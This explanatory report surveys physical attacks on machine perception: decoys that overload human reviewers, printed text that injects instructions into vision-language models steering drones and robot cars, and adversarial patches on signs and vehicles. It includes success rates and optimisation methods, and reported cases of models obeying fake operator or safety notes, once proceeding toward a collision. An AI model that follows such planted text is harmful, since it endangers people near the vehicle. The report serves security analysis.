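Processing time can depend on what is in the scene. A detector has to compare boxes before it can discard overlapping ones. If it compares every box with every other, n boxes need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 12.5 million for 5,000. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, includes a lidar attack in which strong interference slows detection and may lead to a collision, depending on the scenario. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 8.3 metres during a half-second delay, compared with a braking distance of 20 metres. A developer can limit the delay by capping the number of boxes, but the cap may then discard the box around a real pedestrian.

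The safe stop is a different kind of weakness, because the vehicle does what its designers intended. Engineers want a driverless vehicle to stop when it detects an obstacle or loses a sensor, and an attacker can fake the obstacle or disable the sensor. When Sato and colleagues injected a false wall in front of their self-driving vehicle as it travelled at 15 km/h, it stopped and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that a vehicle halted by a blinded camera is open to theft or further interference. Designers could make the vehicle harder to stop, but it would then be more likely to drive on when an obstacle is real.

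Decoys exploit the people who check a system's output. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis for the US Marine Corps, Strom (2021) explains that the American military began to use computer vision on surveillance video because some surveillance systems produced more than 400 gigabytes of data a second, far more than analysts could watch. The software selects what deserves attention, and people check its selections. RAND's experiments did not test attacks that exploit these people.

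An invented example shows how little it may take. Suppose reviewers can check 600 alerts an hour, and the software examines 100,000 candidate objects in that time. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it produces

100,000 × 0.005 = 500 false alerts

and the reviewers can check them all. An opponent then scatters decoys that raise the rate to 2%:

100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000 false alerts, of which reviewers can check 600 / 2,000 = 30%

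If ten real targets also trigger alerts and the reviewers pick alerts at random, they will find about three of the targets. The other seven get through even though the detector flagged them. The unchecked pile grows by 1,400 alerts an hour, so after eight hours the reviewers would need nearly 19 more to clear it, even if no new alerts arrived.

The reviewers reach capacity at a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, so 100 extra alerts an hour use up their slack. They could check the most confident detections first, or raise the confidence threshold until only 600 alerts remain. Either response works if the decoys score lower than the real targets. If the decoys score higher, the real targets drop out first, and the decoys act as a hiding attack. Much therefore depends on whether reviewers can reject a whole group of similar decoys at a glance, which would raise their capacity far above 600.

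### Printed instructions

Vision-language models have made a cruder attack possible. A developer can give such a model a camera image and an order, and let it write the next command for a vehicle or robot. If the image contains text, the model may treat that text as part of its orders. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker places instructions in material that a language model will process.

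Burbano and colleagues tested it on four tasks. In simulation, a drone had to choose the safe roof, and a second drone had to pick out a police car. A driving program had to respond to street photographs, and a small robot car had to stop behind another vehicle. In each task the team added a sign with misleading text and counted how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. Each trial is one model output. The first three rows use pictures that the team had not used to optimise the signs.

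| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a landing roof | 0.00% | 71.38% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
| Identify a police car | 0.00% | 91.00% | 15.00% | 66.50% |
| Drive in street photographs | 2.08% | 81.92% | 33.08% | 51.25% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.28% | 87.76% | 17.40% | 54.29% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.28% | 92.50% | 17.40% | 42.14% |

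GPT-4o was more accurate than InternVL2.5 when there was no sign, but signs misdirected it more easily, which the team attributes to its better text recognition. The signs affected InternVL2.5 less than the last column suggests. In the street photographs, it gave the attacker's answer a third of the time without a sign, and adding one raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

Simulated rain had no consistent effect. It lowered GPT-4o's rate on the police-car task to 80.05% but raised InternVL2.5's to 76.50%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a Spanish-English mix also worked in examples. In some answers, GPT-4o described the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to go ahead.

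The robot-car figures come from photographs taken by the car's camera, so they measure the system's commands rather than actual collisions. The team also ran one closed-loop test, in which the system's reaction changed what it sensed next. A simulated drone flew towards two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. It landed on the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of the runs when that roof had a sign on it.

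Those attackers knew the task and the developer's instructions to the model. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who knows only public information such as the system's name, can't query the deployed device and doesn't know what the user will ask. The attacker tests candidate texts beforehand, then places the chosen text where it is likely to influence the model. Across ten models, the attack produced the intended output 70 to 98% of the time in simulation. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, it succeeded more than 80% of the time despite some motion blur and changes in distance, light and text angle.

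Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) found in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* that the wording of a sign matters a great deal. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, placed a paper note below the baskets, and asked three models where a robot arm should put an item. Averaged over 20 notes, with 1,800 trials per model, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the attacker's answer 29.4% of the time and GPT-4o did so 27.0% of the time, but the rate for Qwen3-VL-32B was only 5.0%. Each trial was one model output, and no arm moved. A friendly note with no instruction never changed the answer.

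The averages combine notes that never worked with notes that usually did. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked with any model. Notes written to look like messages from the system, the operator or a safety authority succeeded in 56.7 to 80.0% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user had phrased the order. Notes that contained a new sorting rule never worked when the user's order stated no rule, but when the order was more explicit and did state one, they succeeded in 38.0% of trials with Gemini and 20.0% with GPT-4o.

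In 99.9% of the successful trials, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. Printed instructions therefore don't fit well with a theory about unfamiliar inputs. Signs and notes are common in the training data, and a robot in a warehouse or on a street has to act on some of them, but the model can't reliably tell the operator's orders from other text in view. When Samarakoon and colleagues masked all text before the model received the picture, the attack success rate fell to zero, but a vehicle with that protection couldn't use road signs.

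These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Even models of similar age differ greatly, so the rates are weak evidence about any particular system of late 2026.

### Whether computation adds anything

Researchers who work on computed patterns can reply that crude methods often fail, and that computation makes an attack dependable. The computed patches described earlier support this, since they worked clearly better than a picture of a real toaster or a plain white square.

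Lidar provides a similar case. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) replayed false returns at the learned detector in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. None of the variations tried produced a false obstacle, because a real car seven metres away reflects from a much wider area and gives many more points than the equipment of the time could fake. Attackers can now inject thousands of points, and the self-driving vehicle in the 2025 test stopped for a fake wall that had not been optimised against a neural network, though the vehicle used a simpler detector. Better hardware may have removed some of the need for optimisation.

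Printed instructions give mixed evidence. For GPT-4o and the landing roof, Burbano and colleagues found that well-chosen words on a plain sign worked in 25.50% of trials, and that also searching over colours raised this to 72.75%. On the police-car task, the same search added only about five points to 86.54%. The search needed repeated queries but no gradients, so it lies between computing a pattern and trying things out. A conventional adversarial patch that the team computed for the landing task succeeded in 10% of trials when it covered 5.5% of the picture and in 40% when it covered 64%. Text did far better, but the patch was tested on a different model, LLaVA, so the two results are not directly comparable.

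A fair comparison would give two teams the same product, the same object to hide and the same number of hours to practise. One team could compute a pattern, while the other could use anything else, such as paint, tape, lights, an odd pose or a printed human figure, which researchers have compared with a computed pattern. The test would also include a covering with the computed pattern's colours and blotch sizes in a scrambled arrangement. If the scrambled version worked as well as the original, the computation would have contributed nothing beyond a conspicuous covering.

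The experimenters would have to count whole tasks, such as whether a car stops, rather than single video frames. They would need about 97 runs for each covering to tell a true success rate of 60% from one of 40%, with the usual 5% false-positive risk and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The pedestrian-patch study described earlier used 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The experimenters would also have to record what each team spent, because an attacker who can get the same result with a roll of tape has little reason to compute an adversarial pattern.

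## Whether a pattern survives distance, angle, light and printing

An attacker who puts a computed pattern on a road sign can't control the camera's position, the daylight or how the software shrinks the image. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that changes in viewpoint alone would make most such attacks harmless to a moving car.

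### Stop signs seen from a moving car

The team perturbed 100 photographs of stop signs by three methods, each meant to hide the sign from YOLO, a widely used detector whose weights they had. They printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed them again. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those perturbed in many small steps. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27% respectively, so the perturbation made almost no difference. The team then fixed larger prints to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with YOLO running on a windscreen camera. YOLO detected the altered signs about as well as the unaltered ones, apart from one that it labelled a sports ball in two frames.

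This was a weak test. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so there were few detected signs for an attack to hide. The evidence on angle came from a single print, which YOLO labelled a toilet from one angle at about 20 centimetres. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that much of their attack was directed at outputs unrelated to stop signs. None of the three methods averaged over viewpoints.

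One of their results suggests the opposite. For 30 further signs, they computed the perturbations on a sign classifier, which produced coarser patterns. The one-step version lowered the recognition rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. These figures are rough because there were so few signs, but they suggest that distance removes fine patterns more easily than coarse ones.

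The paper left open whether anyone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints. Athalye and colleagues did so for small objects with expectation over transformation, and by December three of the four sceptics had built a similar attack on detectors themselves. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 of the videos to compute a pattern T for the whole face of the sign:

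minimise over T: (1/N) · Σ [ highest "stop sign" score of any box in frame i ]

The sum runs over the N frames and uses the highest box score in each, because a detector reports the sign if even one box passes the threshold. For each frame, the program stretched the pattern to fit the sign's eight corners and adjusted its strength to the brightness of the scene.

When the team added three such patterns to the frames digitally, the detector Faster R-CNN found the sign in only 12 of 260 frames, including those used to compute the patterns. The team then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real sign 30 inches across and filmed it while driving past. The two milder patterns fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which changed the sign far more, fooled it most often. The table gives the number of frames in which Faster R-CNN found the sign with this third pattern, next to the figures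 for an ordinary sign.

| Print and background | Far, altered | Far, ordinary | Medium, altered | Medium, ordinary | Near, altered | Near, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark print, trees | 0 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 4 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Bright print, trees | 0 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 1 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Dark print, sky | 14 of 27 | 20 of 27 | 3 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
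| Bright print, sky | 0 of 28 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

The bright print hid the sign from the detector in all seven near frames against trees, but in only two of 24 against the sky. It also hid the sign in every long-range frame against the sky, but the detector found no ordinary signs under those conditions either, so this result is not evidence that the pattern worked. The ordinary signs were only 20 inches, which made them harder to detect, so the comparison probably understates the pattern's effect.

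Distance blurs the adversarial pattern, but it also leaves the detector with less evidence of a stop sign, which can help an attack meant to hide the sign. Lu and colleagues found that nearby signs were the hardest to hide. Distance doesn't help in this way when the attack needs the detector to report something specific, because the camera must resolve enough of the pattern to produce the wrong label.

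The pattern also had some effect on YOLO, which the team had not used to compute it. YOLO detected the bright print in 4 of 35 frames against trees and 31 of 65 against the sky, but without figures for ordinary signs, it is unclear how many of the misses were due to the pattern. Patterns covering only part of the sign mostly failed, even when the changes were extreme. Faster R-CNN also reliably detected the stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues had altered to fool a classifier that was given already cropped images of the signs.

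### From the printer to the network

A pattern degrades at each step between the attacker's file and the network's input. The first step is printing, and ink can't reproduce every colour on a screen. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, compute narrow patches for the edges of traffic signs and keep every colour value between 32 and 223 on the scale of 0 to 255, since printers often get the extremes wrong. Such limits seem to weaken the attack very little. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, varied the weight of the non-printability score, which penalises colours a printer can't reproduce, from zero to five times its usual value, and the attack success rate in computer-rendered scenes barely changed. Those scenes didn't involve a printer, so they don't show how much the score helps once a pattern is printed.

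A road sign is flat, but cloth folds and car doors curve, so some parts of a pattern on them turn away from the camera. A glossy surface also reflects the sky or a lamp, which can wash out part of the pattern. The reflection moves with the camera, so no fixed choice of colours can cancel it from every side.

Ordinary changes in light also alter the pattern. Halving the light roughly halves the difference between the pattern's light and dark areas. The camera can compensate with a longer exposure, which increases motion blur, or by amplifying the signal, which also amplifies noise. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) simulate a camouflaged car whose surface has its own colour, roughness and metallic sheen, separate from the light falling on it. When they left out this separation, the camouflage worked less well, and the average detection score under attack across six detectors in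 simulation rose from 6.8% to 12.6%.

A flat pattern viewed at an angle appears narrower, with its width multiplied by the cosine of the angle from head-on. At 45 degrees it keeps 71% of its width, at 60 degrees half and at 75 degrees about a quarter. The attacker can account for this narrowing when computing the pattern, but can't restore detail that has become too narrow for the camera to record.

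Blur comes from poor focus or movement. If someone wearing a patch walks across the view at 1.5 metres per second and the exposure lasts a fiftieth of a second, the patch moves 3 centimetres during the exposure. Details narrower than that in the direction of movement blur together, even at close range. With an exposure of a five-hundredth of a second, the smear is only 3 millimetres. Motion blur therefore damages the pattern most in dim light, when cameras use longer exposures.

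Sensor noise changes each pixel at random. As in the linear example, these changes mostly cancel, so noise alone rarely undoes a strong pattern. JPEG compression, by contrast, divides a picture into small blocks and stores the fine variation within each block less precisely than the broad variation. This removes detail that many faint perturbations depend on.

Software usually resizes the picture to fit the network. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, explain that resizing mixes neighbouring colours and smooths away fine patterns, and that greater distance from the camera does the same. Lu and colleagues tested this by halving the resolution of attacked pictures and then enlarging them. Faster R-CNN had missed all ten signs whose patterns were computed for a single picture, but it found all ten after resizing.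 With patterns computed over many views, resizing raised detections only from 12 to 27 of the 260 frames, and using a smoothing program to remove fine detail instead raised them to 19.

An attacker can prepare for any of these changes by including them in the average, but some matter more than others. Yuan and Zhang computed some patches with only geometric changes in the average, such as rotation, scale and perspective, and others with only blur, noise and compression. The geometric patches worked over nearly the same range of angles as patches computed with both kinds of change, while the others almost never worked. Including both kinds widened the range of distances somewhat. The study didn't cover lighting, motion blur, print flaws or reflections.

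### How many pixels a pattern gets

The effect of distance is easy to calculate. Take a camera with a 60-degree field of view that records pictures 1,920 pixels wide. At distance d, the picture covers a strip of the scene with a width of

2 × d × tan(30°) ≈ 1.155 × d

At 5 metres the strip is 5.77 metres wide, so a frame 1,920 pixels wide has about 333 pixels per metre. A patch 30 centimetres across spans about 100 pixels, and a detail 1 centimetre across spans 3.3. At 50 metres, each spans a tenth as many. The last column assumes that the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide before detection.

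| Distance | 30 cm patch | 1 cm detail | 1 cm detail after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 100 pixels | 3.3 pixels | 1.1 pixels |
| 10 m | 50 pixels | 1.7 pixels | 0.55 pixels |
| 20 m | 25 pixels | 0.83 pixels | 0.28 pixels |
| 50 m | 10 pixels | 0.33 pixels | 0.11 pixels |

Once details shrink below a pixel, an attacker needs larger areas of colour. The smoothness term described earlier favours them, and Bagley and colleagues build them into the pattern directly. At each step, their program groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into a "superpixel" and gives it one colour. It also adjusts the colours and boundaries to lower the detector's confidence.

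There is a limit to how coarse these patches can be. In software tests on an older version of YOLO, patches with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels had little effect, and going above that number brought no further gain. A square patch 30 centimetres across with 1,000 superpixels has about 32 along each side, each just under a centimetre wide. With the camera above, superpixels of that size shrink to a single pixel at about 16 metres. To keep one pixel per superpixel at 50 metres, the patch would have to be nearly a metre across, or about 2.9 metres if the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels. Other detectors may respond to coarser patterns, and a longer lens would extend all these distances. Still, the calculation helps explain why RAND's patches lost their effect when the drone was more than about 100 feet away.

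### Measurements across viewpoints

Bagley and colleagues tested patches on life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, because photographing a person wearing a patch from many positions is slow and nobody can hold exactly the same pose twice. They showed each patch on a flat screen in front of the cut-out, which let them compare several patches under identical conditions, from 2 to 9 metres away, up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. The superpixel patches usually lowered the detector's confidence further than an older patch did. The effect tended to shrink with distance, but with large, erratic jumps that the team attributes to ambient light and losses in the camera.

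The screen made the comparison fair, but it emits its own light and involves no ink, folds or curved surface, so the test covers distance and angle but leaves out several other losses. When people carried the patches and moved about, the patches only partly suppressed detection and failed in most of the positions tried. The team also tried other detectors in the physical setup, but writes that the results "were not good enough to be reported", although the same patches had transferred well to some of the other detectors in software.

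Yuan and Zhang object to testing a patch at a few chosen viewpoints, because a patch that works there may fail at the positions in between. They also object to the common substitute, in which software rotates and shrinks a flat picture of the patch and pastes it onto a photograph. Instead, they photograph a real place from many sides and reconstruct it as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs of colour. They attach the patch to an object in this reconstruction and can then render the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph.

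To check the renderings, they printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each. The attacker knew the classifier, and a trial counted as a success only if the classifier gave the intended wrong label. The table shows the share of photographs in which the attack worked.

| Distance | Angle from head-on | Real photographs | Rendered scene | Pasted flat patch |
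|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |

From close up and far to the side, the real patch almost never worked, while the pasted patch had a success rate of 60%. A researcher who relied on pasted patches would have badly overestimated the danger from that position and underestimated it beyond 3 metres. The effect of angle was not consistent, since the patches worked better from the side than from the front at 1 to 3 metres. The objects that appeared in most of the photographs may also have differed between positions.

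Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% agreement between their renderings and the photographs, but this figure compares only the two overall averages, 45.96% and 45.26%. Beyond 3 metres, the renderings overstate success by about 15 to 17 percentage points. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge this and base their main conclusions on nearer views.

They then rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 scenes, 28 of them recorded by vehicles on the road. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label worked best near the original camera position and faded quickly as the camera moved away. Patches that only had to hide the object, or cause any wrong label, worked over a wider range. Larger patches raised the success rate but still failed from far away or at steep angles. Patches made without averaging over transformations worked almost nowhere except near the original camera position. Stronger averaging widened the range considerably,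 until further increases brought no consistent gain.

These results apply to an attacker who computes the patch from a single photograph and simulates all other views in software. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs from many distances, and Lu and colleagues used frames from twelve videos. An attacker who prepares that thoroughly might produce patches that work over a wider range than those in AdvScene.

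How much a gap in that range matters depends on the camera's path. Suppose a sign faces straight down the road and stands 3 metres to the side of a car's camera. The camera sees it about 3 degrees from head-on at 50 metres and 17 degrees at 10 metres. With the 60-degree lens from the earlier example, the sign leaves the picture at about 5.2 metres, when the angle reaches 30 degrees. The camera therefore never sees the sign at the steep angles where close-up patches failed. The attacker's main difficulty is resolution at long range. When a person turns round in front of a security camera, the main difficulty is the viewing angle.

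### Changing light on a model car

Lou and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of the effect of lighting. They printed several camouflage designs for a 1:24 scale model car and took about 1,200 photographs of each, from all round the car, in strong, normal and low light. They tested the photographs with YOLOv3, the detector they had also used to compute their own camouflage. The table gives the detector's average precision, where a box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Lower figures mean a stronger attack. GCAC and RAUCA-E2E are camouflage methods from 2025.

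| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| GCAC | 63.5% | 23.5% | 81.5% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 36.1% | 22.1% | 45.3% |
| R-PGA | 30.3% | 18.5% | 36.4% |

The detector detected the plain car equally well in all three kinds of light, so the differences in the other rows come from the camouflage. GCAC was nearly as good as the best designs in normal light but almost useless in low light, which testing only in normal light would not have shown.

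Lou and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the usual practice of optimising for average performance. A pattern that works very well in nine conditions and fails in the tenth can have a better average than one that works fairly well in all ten. Their program therefore looks for combinations of light, distance and angle in which the camouflage does badly and gives them more weight in the next steps. In simulation, the average detection score rose from 6.8% to 9.7% without this reweighting. The R-PGA camouflage still worked less well in low light, where it cut the detector's score by about 55 percentage points, compared with 73 in normal light.

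### What small prints and models can show

In the lighting test, the camera looked down at the model car at angles of 30 and 60 degrees from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to 4.8 to 12 metres from a real car. At 12 metres, those angles would put the camera 6 to 10 metres above the car, roughly the view from a gantry or a low-flying drone. The photographs don't include the almost level view from a following car.

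A scale model's small size can also make an attack look weaker than it would be on a real car. An area 1 centimetre across on the car shrinks to 0.4 millimetres on the model, where slight misalignment or bleeding of the ink matters much more. A full-size print would avoid this problem.

Lou and colleagues ran the physical test only against the detector they had attacked directly. In simulation, the camouflage lowered YOLOv3's score from 52.5% to 2.3%, but it lowered the score of DINO, a newer and more accurate detector, only from 89.9% to 74.2%, and that of GLIP, which also uses text descriptions, from 93.9% to 67.5%. Nothing in the physical results suggests that the camouflage would work better once printed.

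Ji and colleagues tested their edge patches on an even smaller scale. Each patch forms a ring around the sign and covers less than 10% of the picture on average. They printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them in daylight from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, head-on or from 15 degrees to one side, and cropped out the sign. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of the photographs against the classifier used to compute the patches, and in 43.3 to 51.7% against three others. All four classifiers had correctly labelled every unaltered print, so the patches caused these errors. The team had selected patches that transferred well, so the three lower figures are too high for an attacker who can't test patches first.

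A sign on A4 paper is at most 21 centimetres wide, compared with 76 centimetres for the stop sign that Lu and colleagues altered, so the test's longest distance, 1.5 metres, corresponds to about 5.4 metres from a full-size sign. The phone's pictures were 3,072 pixels wide and would normally record more detail than the 1,920-pixel camera in the earlier calculation. The ring's thickness is 4% of the crop's width, or about 3 centimetres on a full-size sign that fills the crop. At 50 metres, the 1,920-pixel camera would record that ring as a line one pixel wide. Ji and colleagues saw success fall as the distance grew from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, which they attribute partly to the smaller image of the sign.

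These tests give good evidence that a printed pattern can fool a classifier in about 60 to 80% of photographs when the attacker has the model's weights, the light is good, and the camera sees the pattern almost head-on from within the equivalent of a few metres. The evidence extends to somewhat longer distances for patterns that cover a whole sign or car, but the success rate then depends heavily on the light and the background.

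There is much less evidence that a small patch works from tens of metres away, or that a patch works when it was computed without access to the target. The missing experiment would film a full-size printed covering continuously from 50 metres down to 5 in several kinds of light, use a plain covering of the same size as a control, and test at least one current detector that the attacker has never inspected. The 2017 drive past altered stop signs comes closest, but the detectors it tested are now about ten years old.

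## Whether fooling a model fools the finished product

A printed pattern can fool a model at a distance and in daylight, but a vehicle doesn't act on single model outputs. A tracker first links the detection boxes from successive frames into one object, and keeps that object on its list if the model misses it in a few frames. A planner then decides whether to brake, steer or carry on, and a controller turns the decision into movement. Some products also store the signs they have read. To change what the vehicle does, an attacker has to get an error through all of these stages, usually without being able to inspect the model.

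### Stop signs that a simulated car still obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied the later stages separately by giving the attacker full knowledge of the detector. They printed stop signs altered by three published hiding attacks: RP2, which adapts the stop-sign stickers described earlier to fool detectors, and the newer SIB and FTE. They filmed the signs at the roadside from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each detector found the sign in nine distance ranges. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the rates they had measured. The car used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and speed control from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program.

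The team tested five pairings of attack and detector, with ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, and the car never crossed the stop line. Yet the most effective attack averaged a 71.2% success rate against its detector, YOLOv2, over the nine ranges.

Much of that 71.2% did not come from the attack, because YOLOv2 never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and misses at those ranges count as successes. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for the unaltered sign is 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. The attacks also tended to be weak at the distances that mattered for stopping. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still found the sign altered by SIB in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to brake.

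Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attack around the car's approach. If a sign of width L is at distance D from a camera with focal length f, its width in the picture is s = Lf/D. For a car that starts at distance D₀ and travels at speed v while its camera takes η frames a second, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign has grown to width s is

F(s) = (D₀ − Lf/s) · η/v

The slope of this function gives the frequency of each size:

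dF/ds = ηLf / (v·s²)

Frames in which the sign is 40 pixels wide are therefore four times as common as frames in which it is 80 pixels wide. Earlier attacks drew sizes evenly from a range, which spent much of the computation on close views that the camera gets only briefly. The redesigned attack draws each size s with probability proportional to 1/s². It also leaves out distances that can't affect the result. Once the car is closer than its braking distance, it can't stop in time even if it detects the sign, and beyond the detector's range, the sign would go undetected anyway.

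The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line. It covers only the speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% (with an added smoothness term) |
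| FTE on YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The new size distribution alone gave about 20% on average and the narrower range alone about 28%, compared with roughly 70% for both together.

The original attacks' zero success rates also depend on how hard the car can brake. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), the stopping distance v²/2a is about 20 metres if the car brakes at 6 m/s² and 36 metres if it brakes at 3.4 m/s². The original FTE pattern hid the stop sign from YOLOv5 in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 metres, but in only 11.8% between 20 and 25 metres. It never made the car run the sign with the stronger brakes, but with the weaker ones it did so in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and 50% with another. An existing T-shirt pattern for hiding pedestrians caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned version caused them in 82%.

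Random deletion probably makes all these attacks look weaker than they are. A tracker drops an object only after several misses in a row. If it needs six and the attack works independently in 60% of frames, the chance of a miss in all of six given frames is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%. Misses in real video cluster, as they do for a vehicle filmed from a drone, and clustered misses produce longer gaps. The simulation is therefore reasonable evidence that the timing of errors matters, but its percentages don't apply to a real car.

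### Four cars on a car-park roof

The same laboratory then tested products whose models it couldn't inspect. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four of these five cars, from the 2023 and 2024 model years: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the team calls the cars C1 to C4 and doesn't say which of the five it left out or which result belongs to which car. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limits, and C2 recognised both.

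The team tested five pairings of car and sign, using a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They attacked each pairing with RP2, SIB and FTE, computing every attack once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which made 30 combinations. The attacks' developers had not published their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and in consultation with the developers. On the original targets, two of the rebuilt attacks came within about three percentage points of their published success rates, and the third exceeded its published rate.

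The researchers put the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the driver a stop sign before reaching it, or a speed limit sign on passing it. Every car displayed every unaltered sign in all three runs.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in every run. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, succeeded in every run against C2's recognition of the stop sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop, because the older figure is generally a share of video frames and the new one is a share of completed approaches.

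The published transfer rates also did not predict which attacks would work. RP2 had the lowest rate, at 18.9%, and SIB had 46.1%. FTE had 89.8%, and its developers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars here. A C2 owner could have found the two working patterns by printing six and driving past each one, without understanding why the other four failed.

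Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. The overall result is firmer because many different combinations failed. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure includes every system sold by all five brands, one of which they didn't test. If that brand was Toyota, excluding it lowers the share to about 19%, and even this assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

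The low speed made the cars harder to fool. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so a hiding attack had to last about five times as long on the roof as it would have on a street.

### A sign remembered for a minute

The length of the approach matters because three of the four cars stored a sign after seeing it briefly. The researchers kept each car still, displayed a sign ahead of it for one or three seconds, and then took the sign away. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past where the sign had stood. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there in every trial, even after a minute, while C1 never did.

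Ordinary tracking typically keeps a lost object for at most about three seconds. These cars seem to store a sign's type and location until they have passed that location, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. This makes a hiding attack much harder, because a single detection at any point in the approach is enough for the car to display the sign. It also makes an appearing attack easier, since the attacker needs only one false detection.

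Suppose the car has m separate moments at which it could register a sign, and the attack works at each with probability f, independently of the others. The chances of success over the whole approach are then

hiding: fᵐ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With ten moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each one hides it at all ten in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches. An attack that makes a sign appear 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of approaches. The second attack is nearly twice as likely to fool the car, even though it fools the model far less often at each moment. RAND's researchers used the same arithmetic to argue that one correct frame in a hundred would reveal a hidden vehicle.

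Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas, with a separate f for each range of distances, to outdoor measurements of printed signs. The first column below is the average share of frames in which the attack hid a stop sign, and the second is the estimated share of approaches to the sign in which it would have stayed hidden throughout.

| Attack | Frames | Whole approaches (estimated) |
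|---|---|---|
| RP2, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, average transfer to six other detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

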